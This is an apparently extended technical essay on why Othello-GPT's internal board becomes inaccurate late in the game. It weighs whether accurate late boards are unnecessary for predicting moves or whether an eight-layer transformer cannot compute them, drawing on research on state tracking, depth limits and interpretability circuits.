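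Two boards are *rest-of-game equivalent* if they allow the same sequences of moves from that point on. This condition is stricter than having the same legal next moves, because boards that share their next moves can still allow different moves later.

Here is an invented example. Only the corners A1 and H1 are empty, and every disc in columns A and H and on the two long diagonals is yours. The two boards differ only at D1:

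| | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | F1 | G1 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board P | empty | yours | mine | mine | mine | mine | mine | empty |
| Board Q | empty | yours | mine | yours | mine | mine | mine | empty |

On both boards the only legal move is A1, which flips B1. On board P, every disc in the row then belongs to the player who just moved, so neither player can play H1 and the game ends. On board Q, the opponent can play H1, because E1, F1 and G1 lie between H1 and the opponent's disc on D1. The colour of D1 therefore doesn't affect which move is legal now, but it does determine whether the game continues afterwards.

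The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, is based on comparing states by their continuations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to sequence models. The theorem concerns finite automata, which have a finite number of states and move from one state to the next with each symbol. In Othello, the boards are the states and the moves are the symbols. In the smallest automaton that accepts a given set of sequences, any two states differ in at least one continuation.

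An automaton that tracks all 64 squares of the board has more states than predicting legal moves in Othello requires. For example, all boards with every square filled are rest-of-game equivalent, because none of them allows a move. The colours of the discs determine who won, but Othello-GPT never has to predict the winner.

Predicting the probabilities of continuations doesn't require distinguishing any more boards than predicting which continuations are legal. Under random play, the probability of a continuation is 1/*m*₁ × 1/*m*₂ × …, where each *m* is the number of legal moves at that step. Boards with the same legal continuations have the same number of legal moves at each step, so each continuation has the same probability from each of those boards.

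This makes the no-need explanation more precise. Training directly rewards the model for distinguishing boards with different legal next moves, and it may also reward distinctions that matter only later in the game. It never rewards distinguishing between rest-of-game equivalent boards, but those distinctions still affect a probe's accuracy across all 64 squares.

### What do the last few moves require?

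With one empty square, the answer is always that square, because training compares each prediction with a move that a player actually made.

When two squares are empty, either or both may be legal moves. Whether a square is legal depends only on the discs along the lines through it, which are the squares a chess queen could reach from it on an empty board. There are 21 such squares for an edge or corner square, 23 for a square one step in from the edge, and 25 for a square two steps in.

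Even on these lines, the colours of many discs don't matter. If a line has no gaps between the empty square and the edge, the player to move can outflank along it exactly when the nearest disc is the opponent's and at least one disc further along is the player's own. For an empty corner with three full lines, the model needs the colours of the three neighbouring discs and, for each neighbour that is the opponent's, whether the rest of that line contains any of the player's own discs.

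Some discs can't affect any later move either. A move flips discs only along lines through the square just played, and only the discs on those lines determine which ones flip. A disc that isn't on a line through any empty square can never influence where someone may play. In the example with A1 and H1 empty, 32 of the 62 discs lie on such lines. The other 30 could all be mislabeled without affecting any prediction for the rest of the game.

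Counting shows how quickly the requirements shrink. Suppose we know which *k* squares are empty and that the game continues. There are at most 2^*k* − 1 possible sets of legal moves, one for each non-empty selection of those squares. For continuations, let *F*(*k*) be the largest possible number of different futures, including the one in which the game is already over. Each empty square is either illegal or legal and followed by one of *F*(*k* − 1) futures, so

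*F*(*k*) = (1 + *F*(*k* − 1))^*k*, with *F*(0) = 1

Subtracting the future in which the game is over gives the last column of this table:

| Empty squares | Ways to colour the discs | Next-move classes, at most | Rest-of-game classes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 × 10^18 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 7 | 999 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 15 | about 10^12 |

Many of the colourings never occur in a real game, so the second column overstates the variety of late boards. The last two columns show that with four empty squares, there are at most 15 possible answers for the next move, but predicting legal moves for the rest of the game could require distinguishing up to a trillion classes of board. With five empty squares, the limit on rest-of-game classes exceeds the number of colourings, so this count no longer shows that any boards are equivalent.

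### Is it enough to know which squares are empty?

The simplest shortcut would ignore colours and spread probability evenly over the empty squares. With *k* empty squares and *m* legal moves, this gives each legal move a probability of 1/*k*, while the best prediction gives it 1/*m*. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the move played, measured in nats, so the shortcut adds

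ln *k* − ln *m* = ln(*k*/*m*)

After move 50, with 10 empty squares and 5 legal moves, a model that spread its probability evenly over the empty squares would put half of it on illegal moves. Its loss would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, higher than if it spread its probability evenly over only the legal moves.

Cao and colleagues calculated that Othello-GPT has a 7.1% chance of making an illegal move by move 58. Even if all of that chance came from a single late move, the model would put only about 7% of its probability on illegal moves there, compared with 50% for the shortcut. So the model must be using disc colours, or something closely related to them, for most of the late game.

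The shortcut causes no errors only when every empty square is legal. Nanda and colleagues noted that this becomes more likely as the board fills up, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose each disc's colour is a coin flip and every other square on the lines from an empty square is filled. A line of *n* discs then allows outflanking with probability ½ × (1 − ½^(*n*−1)). An empty corner, with three lines of seven discs, would be legal 87% of the time, and an empty C3, with eight shorter lines, 96%.

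The shortcut would do worse on real boards, because discs of the same colour cluster and squares often stay empty because they were rarely playable. Even at 87%, it would put 13% of its probability on illegal moves. A useful shortcut therefore must use some information about colours, but it may not need the full board, or even the "minimum set" of squares that the model often gets right too late.

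A wrong disc on the internal board increases the model's training loss only if it changes the predicted moves. The size of the increase depends on the kind of mistake. With five legal moves, spreading probability evenly over those five and one illegal move adds ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats. Giving one of the legal moves a probability of only 1%, and dividing the rest evenly among the other four, adds 0.43 nats on average. Training pushes the model to get a disc right roughly in proportion to this increase multiplied by how often the disc affects the predicted moves. Late in the game, some discs never affect them and many others rarely do.

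### Can the late board help with later predictions?

A disc that doesn't affect the next move might matter five moves later. Attention at later positions can read what earlier layers computed, so the internal board after move 40 could help predict moves 42 to 60 as well as move 41.

Training can reward both uses. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separated them by imagining that each position had its own copy of the weights. If θᵢ is the copy at position *i* and ℓⱼ the loss at position *j*, the total gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) is

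Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction, while those with *j* > *i* change the computation at one position so that later predictions improve.

In a 60-move game, the model predicts the next move from 59 positions. What it computes after move 10 can help with 49 later predictions, after move 50 with 9, and after move 59 with none. The number of later predictions doesn't determine how much the computation helps them in total, but the predictions left near the end also depend on fewer disc colours. So as the game nears its end, the board is needed less both for the current prediction and for later ones.

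The order of the layers also limits when the model can use its internal board. If the board is complete only after layer 6, later positions in the move sequence can use it only in layers 7 and 8. Partial information from earlier layers can be used in more layers, so it may be more useful than the finished board.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways a transformer could prepare for later positions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it reduces the loss at later ones. With "breadcrumbs", information that helps the current prediction happens to help later predictions too. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position could not change the computation at earlier positions.

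The first experiment used an artificial task that favours pre-caching. At each step the model received a random number *x*. With probability *p* it had to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it had to repeat the current number. The sine of the current number was useless at its own position but could be useful later. At *p* = 0.01, a two-layer transformer with ordinary training reached a scaled loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic one. Linear probes found the sine in the ordinary model's activations after the first layer. The chance that none of the next ten outputs uses a given sine is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so training can make a transformer compute something it usually won't need.

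The effect was much smaller in language. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier positions therefore came from breadcrumbs, though Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

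Othello probably lies between these cases. In the middle of the game, many disc colours are useful for both current and later predictions, so breadcrumbs would be enough to preserve them. Late in the game, more colours become useless for the current prediction, and only pre-caching would favour computing them. The artificial task shows that pre-caching can be enough to make a model compute information it needs only later, but that information was one easily computed number, whereas a disc's colour can depend on a long history of flips.

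### Do transformers keep information that the next prediction doesn't need?

Some transformers do. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can work out a probability for each hidden state. These probabilities, called the belief state, contain all the information that past symbols give about future ones.

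One of their processes repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the transformer's stored states closely matched distances between the true belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where *R*² is the share of variation that a fit explains). They matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). If the transformer had kept only what the next prediction required, it would have stored belief states that give the same prediction in the same way.

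The belief states could be read well only from all layers together. A probe that reads one layer at a time, like those used on Othello-GPT, could miss information spread across layers.

Shai and colleagues argue that a distinction that doesn't affect the next symbol may affect a later one, so a model that discards it will eventually predict less accurately. A theorem supports this argument for recurrent networks, which pass a fixed-size summary from one step to the next. They call the implication "much less obvious" for transformers. A transformer can look back at all the moves so far at every position, so it can compute a disc's colour when that colour becomes relevant, even if no earlier position stored it.

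They also suggest that belief states in Othello correspond to boards, because each board determines the distribution of future moves. But late in the game, many boards share the same distribution, so a model could keep the full belief state and still lose track of disc colours. The processes they study also never end, unlike Othello games, so there are always later predictions to prepare for.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a walker that takes 20 random steps on a grid and must finish at a fixed point. The walker's position and the number of steps taken determine the probabilities of all later steps, but predicting the next step often requires less information. In one version, obstacles leave the walker with the same two options, up and down, at three different positions.

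One- and two-layer transformers still distinguished these positions. Right after the first attention layer, the walker's average displacement and the logarithm of the time explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations. The MLP then turned this information into next-step predictions, and the position became harder to read. The extra detail took little computation because a single attention head could obtain the average displacement by averaging the moves so far.

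These results show that training on the next symbol doesn't by itself make a transformer discard everything else, but they don't show what happens near the end of a sequence, because the grid transformers received only the first 8 of the 20 steps. An Othello board is also harder to compute, since averaging past moves doesn't reveal which discs have flipped.

### Do the model's moves distinguish boards correctly?

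Vafa and colleagues tested whether models' predictions respect the true state of a process, without looking at the models' activations. They argue that checking only the next move can be misleading. In their example, a version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it has no information about the board.

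Their *compression* test takes two move sequences that lead to the same board. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one sequence and checks that every move in them also has a probability above 1% after the other sequence. A single exception counts as a failure. The *distinction* test takes two different boards and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that are among the model's.

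They applied both tests to the original Othello models, with 1,000 samples for each:

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games (Othello-GPT) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These tests can reveal problems that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. Transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan predicted a legal next turn almost every time, but their compression scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.50.

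Othello-GPT also did well when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal moves. Even when they replaced half of the moves with the legal move that the model ranked lowest, 97% of the games stayed legal, so its late predictions can't depend on the game following a familiar course. When they replaced 10% of the championship model's moves in the same way, only 1% of games stayed legal.

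The tests provide less evidence about Othello-GPT's internal board late in the game. Vafa and colleagues found sequences with the same board by simulating 1,000 random games and looking for boards that occurred in at least two. Random games diverge quickly, so most of these boards probably come from the opening. The sampled continuations run to the end of the game, but they test only the model's moves. In the distinction test, two games of the same length usually have different squares filled, so a model can tell many pairs apart without tracking disc colours.

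A model also doesn't need to compute the full board at every position to get whole continuations right. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model accepts all legal continuations and no others if and only if it correctly identifies the legal next moves after every possible sequence. A transformer could do this by working out the relevant discs afresh before each move.

### Can a wrong board still give the right moves?

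*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* fine-tuned networks trained on Othello to output the true board, then checked whether the whole predicted board was right and whether it allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The legal moves often matched even when the board was wrong. The plotted results are for Mamba models, an alternative to the transformer. The authors conclude that such networks often recover "enough of" the board to determine the next moves.

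The no-need explanation predicts this, but some of it would also happen by chance. Many discs don't affect the next move, so even randomly placed errors would often leave the legal moves unchanged. The match rate would show that the networks track relevant discs more accurately only if it were higher than the rate for boards with the same number of randomly placed errors.

A second, more informative experiment assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalised from the board, its predictions should separate different boards. A score of 1 means it separates them perfectly, and 0 means its predictions are uninformative. The transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. The four other types of network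 also scored lower for pairs with the same legal moves.

Pre-training on Othello moves also lowered the transformer's overall score for separating boards, from 0.843 for an untrained network to 0.624. Learning to predict moves seems to have made it treat more boards alike, especially those with the same legal next moves. But the experiment used only openings of at most ten moves, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't test whether it becomes stronger late in the game.

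Other results in the same paper show that pre-training provides useful information about disc colours. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pre-training. Legal moves alone don't determine which colour has more discs. Fine-tuning can teach a network new computations, so this doesn't prove that the full board was already there, but the result would be unlikely if the pre-trained network kept only the legal moves.

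The paper argues that how a network generalises to new tasks can show which of several readable states it uses, and that a probe can't. But the probe and intervention results are more direct evidence on the late-game question, because fine-tuning on new tasks changes the network under study.

### Why would an unneeded board become inaccurate?

A lack of need explains why training might leave errors in the late board uncorrected, but not what causes them. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the computation that tracks discs at move 20 also runs at move 50. Training doesn't penalise correct labels that no prediction uses, so if this computation worked equally well late in the game, the internal board would stay accurate even where it wasn't needed, like the surplus position information in the grid transformers.

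If the network switched to a different computation late in the game, accuracy could fall even if late boards were no harder to compute. This is possible because the model has information about the move number, and switching could free space in the residual stream for something more useful. If the network doesn't switch, late boards must be harder for the shared weights, for example because more flips have accumulated. In that case, both explanations, no need and no ability, would be partly true.

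## Can a transformer with eight layers compute the late board at all?

An ordinary program computes an Othello board by updating it after each move, so a full game takes up to 60 updates in a row. Othello-GPT processes all the moves in parallel and has only eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time. A transformer can also combine moves in larger groups, however. According to the inability explanation, eight layers are too few to compute an accurate late board, but neither theory nor experiments show this for a 60-move game.

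### Why can't the model update the board one move at a time?

Let *B*ₜ be the board after move *t*. A program computes it from the previous board and the latest move:

*B*ₜ = update(*B*ₜ₋₁, move *t*)

In a transformer, later positions can use a finished board only in later layers. If layer 6 finishes the board after move 40, layer 7 can use it at the next position to compute the board after move 41, and layer 8 can use that to compute the board after move 42. No layer is left to do the same for move 43. Even a chain that started in the first layer could cover only eight moves.

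A commenter in an online discussion of Othello-GPT made a stronger argument. If the model finishes its boards at about the same layer for every position, it can't use one position's finished board to compute another's, because both are finished by the time either is available. The model can therefore only use partial results from earlier positions, such as a rough board that is usually but not always right. For example, a component that computes which discs a move flipped would need its own results from earlier moves as input, and a transformer can't provide them.

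This short game shows how flips depend on one another:

| Move | Player and square | Discs flipped | D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black C5 | D5 | black |
| 2 | White C6 | D5 | white |
| 3 | Black D6 | D5 | black |
| 4 | White E6 | D6, E5 | black |
| 5 | Black F4 | E4 | black |
| 6 | White C4 | C5, D5 | white |
| 7 | Black D7 | D5, D6 | black |

D5 flips five times in seven moves. The last flip happens only because D4 is still black, which lets Black outflank D5 and D6 from D7. D4 is still black only because Black flipped E4 on move 5. If E4 had stayed white, White's C4 would have outflanked D4, and D7 would have been illegal. A program that follows the rules has to work through these steps in order.

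The model could get D5 right in easier ways, however. A disc always has the colour of the player who last placed or flipped it, so the model doesn't need to count flips. It can also use the fact that every move is legal. Black could play D7 only by outflanking something. Five of the eight directions from D7 lead straight to empty squares, and the diagonals through C6 and E6 reach an empty square after one disc. That leaves the column, so D6 must have been white and is now black. D5 must be black too, because it either was already black or flipped with D6. The model could work this out from only which squares are filled.

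Such inferences probably become less useful as the game goes on. On a fuller board, any of several lines could have made a move legal, so the move's legality reveals less about any one disc.

### What could "cannot" mean?

The claim that Othello-GPT cannot compute the late board has three possible meanings:

- An architectural limit: no choice of weights would give a network of this size an accurate late board.
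- A training failure: suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them.
- A capacity trade-off: the network could compute the late board, but only by using components that reduce the training loss more when they do something else.

A capacity trade-off is the borderline case mentioned earlier, which fits either explanation.

An architectural limit is the hardest of the three to prove. Othello has a finite number of possible games, so a very wide network of any depth could in principle store the right board for every one. The question is therefore whether a network with eight layers, 512 numbers per position and 25 million parameters can compute the late board.

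### Can the model combine moves instead?

A transformer can track a state without computing all the earlier states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) treats each input as a function that turns one state into the next. In Othello, each move would be a function from boards to boards. Two of these functions can be combined into one that covers both moves, and two of the combined functions into one that covers four. After six rounds, a combined function can cover 64 moves, which is more than a whole game, so eight layers would be enough if each round took one layer.

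Liu and colleagues prove that this method works for any process with a finite number of states, so a transformer can track *T* steps with a depth proportional to log *T*. But the width of their construction grows with the number of states, and the width of its MLPs grows with the square of that number. Othello has up to 2⁴ × 3⁶⁰ arrangements of the board, about 7 × 10²⁹, because the four centre squares are always black or white and each of the other 60 can be black, white or empty. Many of these arrangements can't occur in a game, but the general construction would still be far too wide for Othello-GPT.

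A method designed for Othello might need much less width, since each move affects only the lines through one square. But combining Othello moves is more complicated than combining rearrangements of five objects, which always amount to one of 120 rearrangements. Each Othello move can change what the next one flips, so the effect of several moves depends on the board before them, and a function that combines them would have to cover every possible starting board.

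The model might avoid some of this work by tracking a simpler summary of the board. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) analyses summaries that a model can update without knowing the full state. In Othello, the set of filled squares is such a summary, because each move adds one square to it. But the colours of a few chosen discs usually can't be updated without knowing other discs. In the example above, updating D5 required the colour of D4, which depended on E4. The model therefore can't track only the discs it needs, and a mistake about one disc can lead to mistakes about others.

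### What do the theorems say about fixed depth?

Some processes need only a constant number of layers, however long the input. For example, one transformer layer can work out whether a light is on after many presses of a switch. Its attention adds up the presses, and its MLP checks whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers is enough for every "solvable" process. These are the processes that can be built in a certain way from counters and resettable memory units, which store the last value written to them.

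A square in Othello resembles a resettable memory unit, because it keeps the colour of the last player who placed or flipped a disc there. If the model had already computed which moves flipped D5, one more attention layer could find the latest of them. But finding those moves requires the colours of other discs.

Permutations of five objects are the standard example of a process that isn't solvable. Composing a long list of them means working out the final order after all the rearrangements. This is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of constant depth can solve. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though no one has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable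 width can correctly compose lists of these permutations of every length.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that tracking a chess board is just as hard when each move gives only a piece's starting and final squares. Their proof uses chess moves to rearrange five pieces. A sequence of 12 moves swaps two of them, and further sequences can keep rearranging them indefinitely.

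This proof doesn't apply to Othello, where every move fills a square permanently and the game ends after at most 60 moves. A similar result would have to be about larger boards. An ordinary program can compute the position on an *n*-by-*n* board in time polynomial in *n*, because it checks at most eight lines for each move. But none of these theorems shows whether constant-depth circuits could do it, or whether the task is as hard as composing permutations.

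How the moves are written also matters. Merrill and colleagues note that standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the board easier to track. In Othello, the guarantee that every move is legal could help similarly, as it did with D7.

Even a proof that Othello needs more depth on larger boards wouldn't settle the question for Othello-GPT. It would show that no fixed depth is enough for every board size, but eight layers could still be enough for the standard board. Such a proof would also apply only to networks that are correct on every input, and a probe could find a very accurate board in a network that fails on rare games.

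### How many layers do 60 steps take in practice?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give a formula for a depth that is always enough. For any process with a finite number of states, some transformer with this many layers can process *n* steps:

4 × ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up. For 60 steps, the formula gives 29 layers. With eight layers, the guarantee covers only a single step. However, the theorem shows only that 29 layers are enough, not that a shallower network such as Othello-GPT would fail.

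They also trained transformers to compose the 60 even permutations of five objects. The models were 512 numbers wide, like Othello-GPT, and had between 6 and 24 layers. For each depth, Merrill and Sabharwal recorded the longest sequence at which the best model was at least 95% accurate. The results roughly followed the line

layers = 4.8 × log₂ *n* − 15.8

According to this line, eight layers are enough for about 31 steps, and 60 steps need about 13 layers. More width helped much less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added about 7 steps.

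It is probably a coincidence that the 31 steps are close to move 30, where Othello-GPT starts getting the moves right before the board. Every permutation in a sequence can affect the final position of every object, while an Othello move often leaves most of the board unchanged. On the other hand, Othello has far more states, and Othello-GPT, unlike these models, never sees the true state during training.

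The line isn't a strict limit for permutations either. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) fine-tuned language models on sequences of 100 permutations. Most of its tests used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and is 768 numbers wide. The models were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, even though the formula above gives about 16 layers for 100 steps.

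### How do transformers learn to track a state?

Li, Guo and Andreas compared their models with several possible methods. If a model composed the permutations one at a time, each layer would add one correct state, so a probe's accuracy would rise linearly with depth. If it combined them in groups that doubled in size at each layer, the number of correct states would also double at each layer.

They found the doubling pattern. They also changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the models on it, and restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at a chosen layer. If this brought back the original answer, the model was still using that part of the sequence at that layer. The length they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as the doubling method predicts. They found no evidence that any model composed the permutations one at a time.

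Some models first worked out whether the total rearrangement was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible answers, and then used doubling to find the right one among those left. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. The models that used only doubling generally did better on longer sequences. So a transformer may not learn the more reliable method even when it can.

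*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that the board at each layer is accurate up to some move and then gets worse, which a depth limit of this kind would explain. But Othello-GPT can't be relying on doubling alone, because doubling would have combined only eight moves after three layers, and a probe at that depth already labels about 97% of squares correctly, averaged over the whole game. The model must also have approximate rules that work without the full history.

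### Could training be the problem?

Liu and colleagues showed that suitable weights can be hard to find. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers to track 19 processes for 100 steps. The best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate for every process, but training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy fell as training continued.

Most of these models saw the true state at every step. Othello-GPT sees only one randomly chosen legal move, which gives incomplete information about the board. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of weaker supervision:

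- When the models saw only part of the state at each step, such as one object's place in a permutation, the best accuracy was still 99.6% or higher.
- When they saw the full state at only a few random steps, transformers sometimes failed to learn permutations of five objects, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, still learned them.

Othello-GPT's training is closer to the first case, because every move provides some information about the board. So indirect supervision alone doesn't explain why the internal board is inaccurate late in the game.

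Another possibility is that the model learns late boards separately from early ones. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers composing permutations seem to learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. If Othello-GPT does something similar, training on early boards would help it less with late ones, even though it uses the same weights for both. Late boards are also more varied, so a separate solution would have to cover more cases.

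More training on the same kind of games may not make the late board more accurate. *MetaOthello* trained models with Othello-GPT's depth and width for 250 passes over 20 million games, and training converged well before the end. But the training loss can level off while the internal board is still becoming more accurate, or it can level off at a poor solution that further training doesn't change.

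### Do deeper Othello models have a better board?

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with between one and eight layers. Even a model with one layer and one attention head predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, and the best of the larger models reached 99.9%.

Their linear probes on the eight-layer model were almost exactly as accurate as those of Nanda and colleagues. The shares of squares that the probes got wrong show how much each layer adds:

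| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares wrong | 9.2% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

From layer 2 to layer 6, each layer removes a little over 40% of the remaining errors. After that, the error rate stays the same. If too few layers were the only problem, we would expect layers 7 and 8 to keep improving the board. Those layers may instead turn the board into moves, or another layer of the same kind might not fix the remaining errors. Wrong labels after forfeited turns are unlikely to be the main cause, because Cao and colleagues found about the same error rate with corrected labels.

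A given layer encoded the board about equally accurately in models of different depths. For example, the first layer of a one-layer model did about as well as the first layer of an eight-layer model. So the shallower models don't seem to fit the same computation into fewer layers, which suggests that depth matters for computing the board, at least up to about six layers.

These accuracies are averages over whole games, so they don't show whether shallower models' boards become less accurate earlier in the game, as we would expect if depth were the limit. Rounding could also hide small improvements to late boards in layers 7 and 8.

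### Does the model have spare capacity?

Nanda thought that Othello-GPT was probably larger than it needed to be to perform well, and found that it had fully computed the board by layer 4, about halfway through. But a network with plenty of capacity to predict legal moves can still lack the capacity to compute the late board perfectly. Nanda also thought the board was much harder to compute in Othello than in chess, because a single move can change discs far away.

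The residual stream probably has enough room to store the board. Two independent numbers per square are enough to distinguish mine, yours and empty, so 64 squares need at most 128 of its 512 dimensions. Computing the right values may take much more of the network, particularly if it needs separate rules for many unusual positions.

Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which may also have reduced its usable capacity. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, so networks often learn to do the same computation in several places. Nanda found some signs of this in Othello-GPT. Dropout could also discourage long chains of computation, because a chain fails if any of its steps fails.

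The best evidence that the model has layers to spare comes from Baldwin, who reversed the model's internal record of whose turn it was. When Baldwin did this after layer 3, the remaining layers rebuilt a roughly coherent board, though with errors. The later layers can therefore do much of the board computation. But Baldwin shows the rebuilt boards only for individual positions. Changing whose turn it is also mostly means swapping "mine" and "yours", which may be easier than computing the board from the moves.

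### Do recurrent networks keep track of the late board?

A recurrent network updates its summary of the sequence after every input, so even with only one layer it can make 60 updates in a row during an Othello game. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a one-layer recurrent network learned to compose permutations in sequences of every length tested, while transformers needed more layers for longer sequences.

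A recurrent network trained on Othello would therefore be a good test of the inability explanation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* includes two such networks, along with a transformer and two versions of Mamba. In one set of the paper's generalisation tests, the transformer consistently did worse than the others. But the paper's Othello tests covered only openings, not late boards.

The Othello Mamba project trained Mamba on Othello moves. According to a short summary of the project, Mamba had a more accurate internal board than Othello-GPT and learned from fewer games, but took longer to train than a transformer of the same size. The summary also says that Mamba became less accurate as the game progressed. It gives no numbers, and doesn't make clear whether the drop in accuracy was in the board or the predicted moves.

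At first, this seems to count against a depth limit, since Mamba also updates a summary at every step. But Merrill and colleagues prove that Mamba has much the same theoretical limits as a transformer. Each layer updates its summary only by scaling the old values and adding new ones:

new summary = *A* × old summary + *B* × input

*A* and *B* can depend on the input but not on the old summary. In Othello, the discs that a move flips depend on the board before it, so a single Mamba layer can't apply the rules move by move. In the permutation experiments, Mamba also needed more layers for longer sequences. If Mamba's internal board gets worse late in the game, the cause could be that it has too few layers to compute the board or that it doesn't need to, just as in Othello-GPT.

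## What does the model rely on late in the game?

Researchers have found components of Othello-GPT that could be part of a shortcut used late in the game, but nobody has identified a complete shortcut. Most of the known components either compute the board or read it, and after move 30, editing the internal board still changes the predicted moves.

### Finding the empty squares

Any late shortcut would depend on which squares are empty, and the first layer already computes this almost completely. Each token in the move list corresponds to a filled square, so attention can gather this information in one step by collecting the earlier tokens.

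Nanda and colleagues confirmed this from the model's weights. They calculated what the first layer's attention heads write into the residual stream when they attend to a given move, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones) averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, so attending to a move marks its square as "not empty". A probe's accuracy at telling empty from filled squares rises from 76.8% before this attention step to 98.9% after it.

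A working note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, traces the circuit in more detail. The first layer's MLP seems to have one neuron per playable square that activates only when a player has just filled that square. One attention head carries forward the location of the previous move, and another carries forward the location of the move before that. Other heads attend to all the earlier moves of one player. The note suggests, without a test, that these heads carry the older moves.

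This circuit doesn't use disc colours, and it needs one layer however long the game is. A head that spreads its attention over 30 moves gives each about 3% of it, so the signal could weaken late in the game. But Wong's probe for empty squares was perfect after this step, at least on the smaller board. A shortcut would also need some information about colours, in addition to which squares are empty.

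### Working out disc colours with local rules

The working note comes from a 2024 project to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT. The project's researchers proposed that the model computes disc colours by adding up many local rules, each of which is usually but not always right. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, works through one of them:

*If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both filled, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

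Here "yours" means belonging to the player who placed A4. To see why the rule usually works, suppose A4 outflanked something along this row. B4 must then have flipped, and C4 either flipped too or was the disc at the far end of the outflanked row, so both now belong to the player who placed A4. D4 is less certain, because if the row ended at C4, D4 could be empty or hold either player's disc.

The rule uses only the latest move and the set of filled squares, which the first layer provides, so it doesn't need any colours. A neuron in the second layer's MLP applies the rule. The first layer's neuron for A4 activates this neuron, and another first-layer neuron suppresses it if B4 has not been played.

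A4 can also be legal because of pieces on a diagonal or along the edge of the board, in which case B4 and C4 might not flip. In 13 of 50 test games, at least one of these two squares was not "yours" after A4. In six of those games, one of the squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule requires. In the other seven, both squares were filled but at least one was "mine". The neuron was active anyway and shifted the model's internal board the wrong way.

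Five of the seven misfires happened after move 30. This fits the earlier point that a move's legality reveals less about any one disc on a fuller board. But the sample is tiny, and edge squares like A4 are often playable only late in the game.

Later layers corrected all seven errors. The two slowest corrections, at move 26 in one game and move 51 in another, took until the fifth layer. At move 58, the probe already read C4 correctly after the fourth layer. If the model were running out of layers late in the game, we would expect late errors to take longer to correct, but in this sample they did not.

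The model can also copy colours from earlier positions. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes that attention heads average a disc's recent colours, giving more weight to more recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one game, the model's estimate for D3 was wrong at position 19. Attention in the second layer corrected it, apparently by using position 16, where D3 had flipped.

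To test this idea, the thesis predicted each attention layer's effect on the board from a few directions in the residual stream, including those for disc colours and flips. Over 64,000 games, the predicted colours matched the real ones for 81.8% of filled squares, and the match reached 97% for some combinations of layer, position and square. So copying explains much of what attention does to the board, but only approximately.

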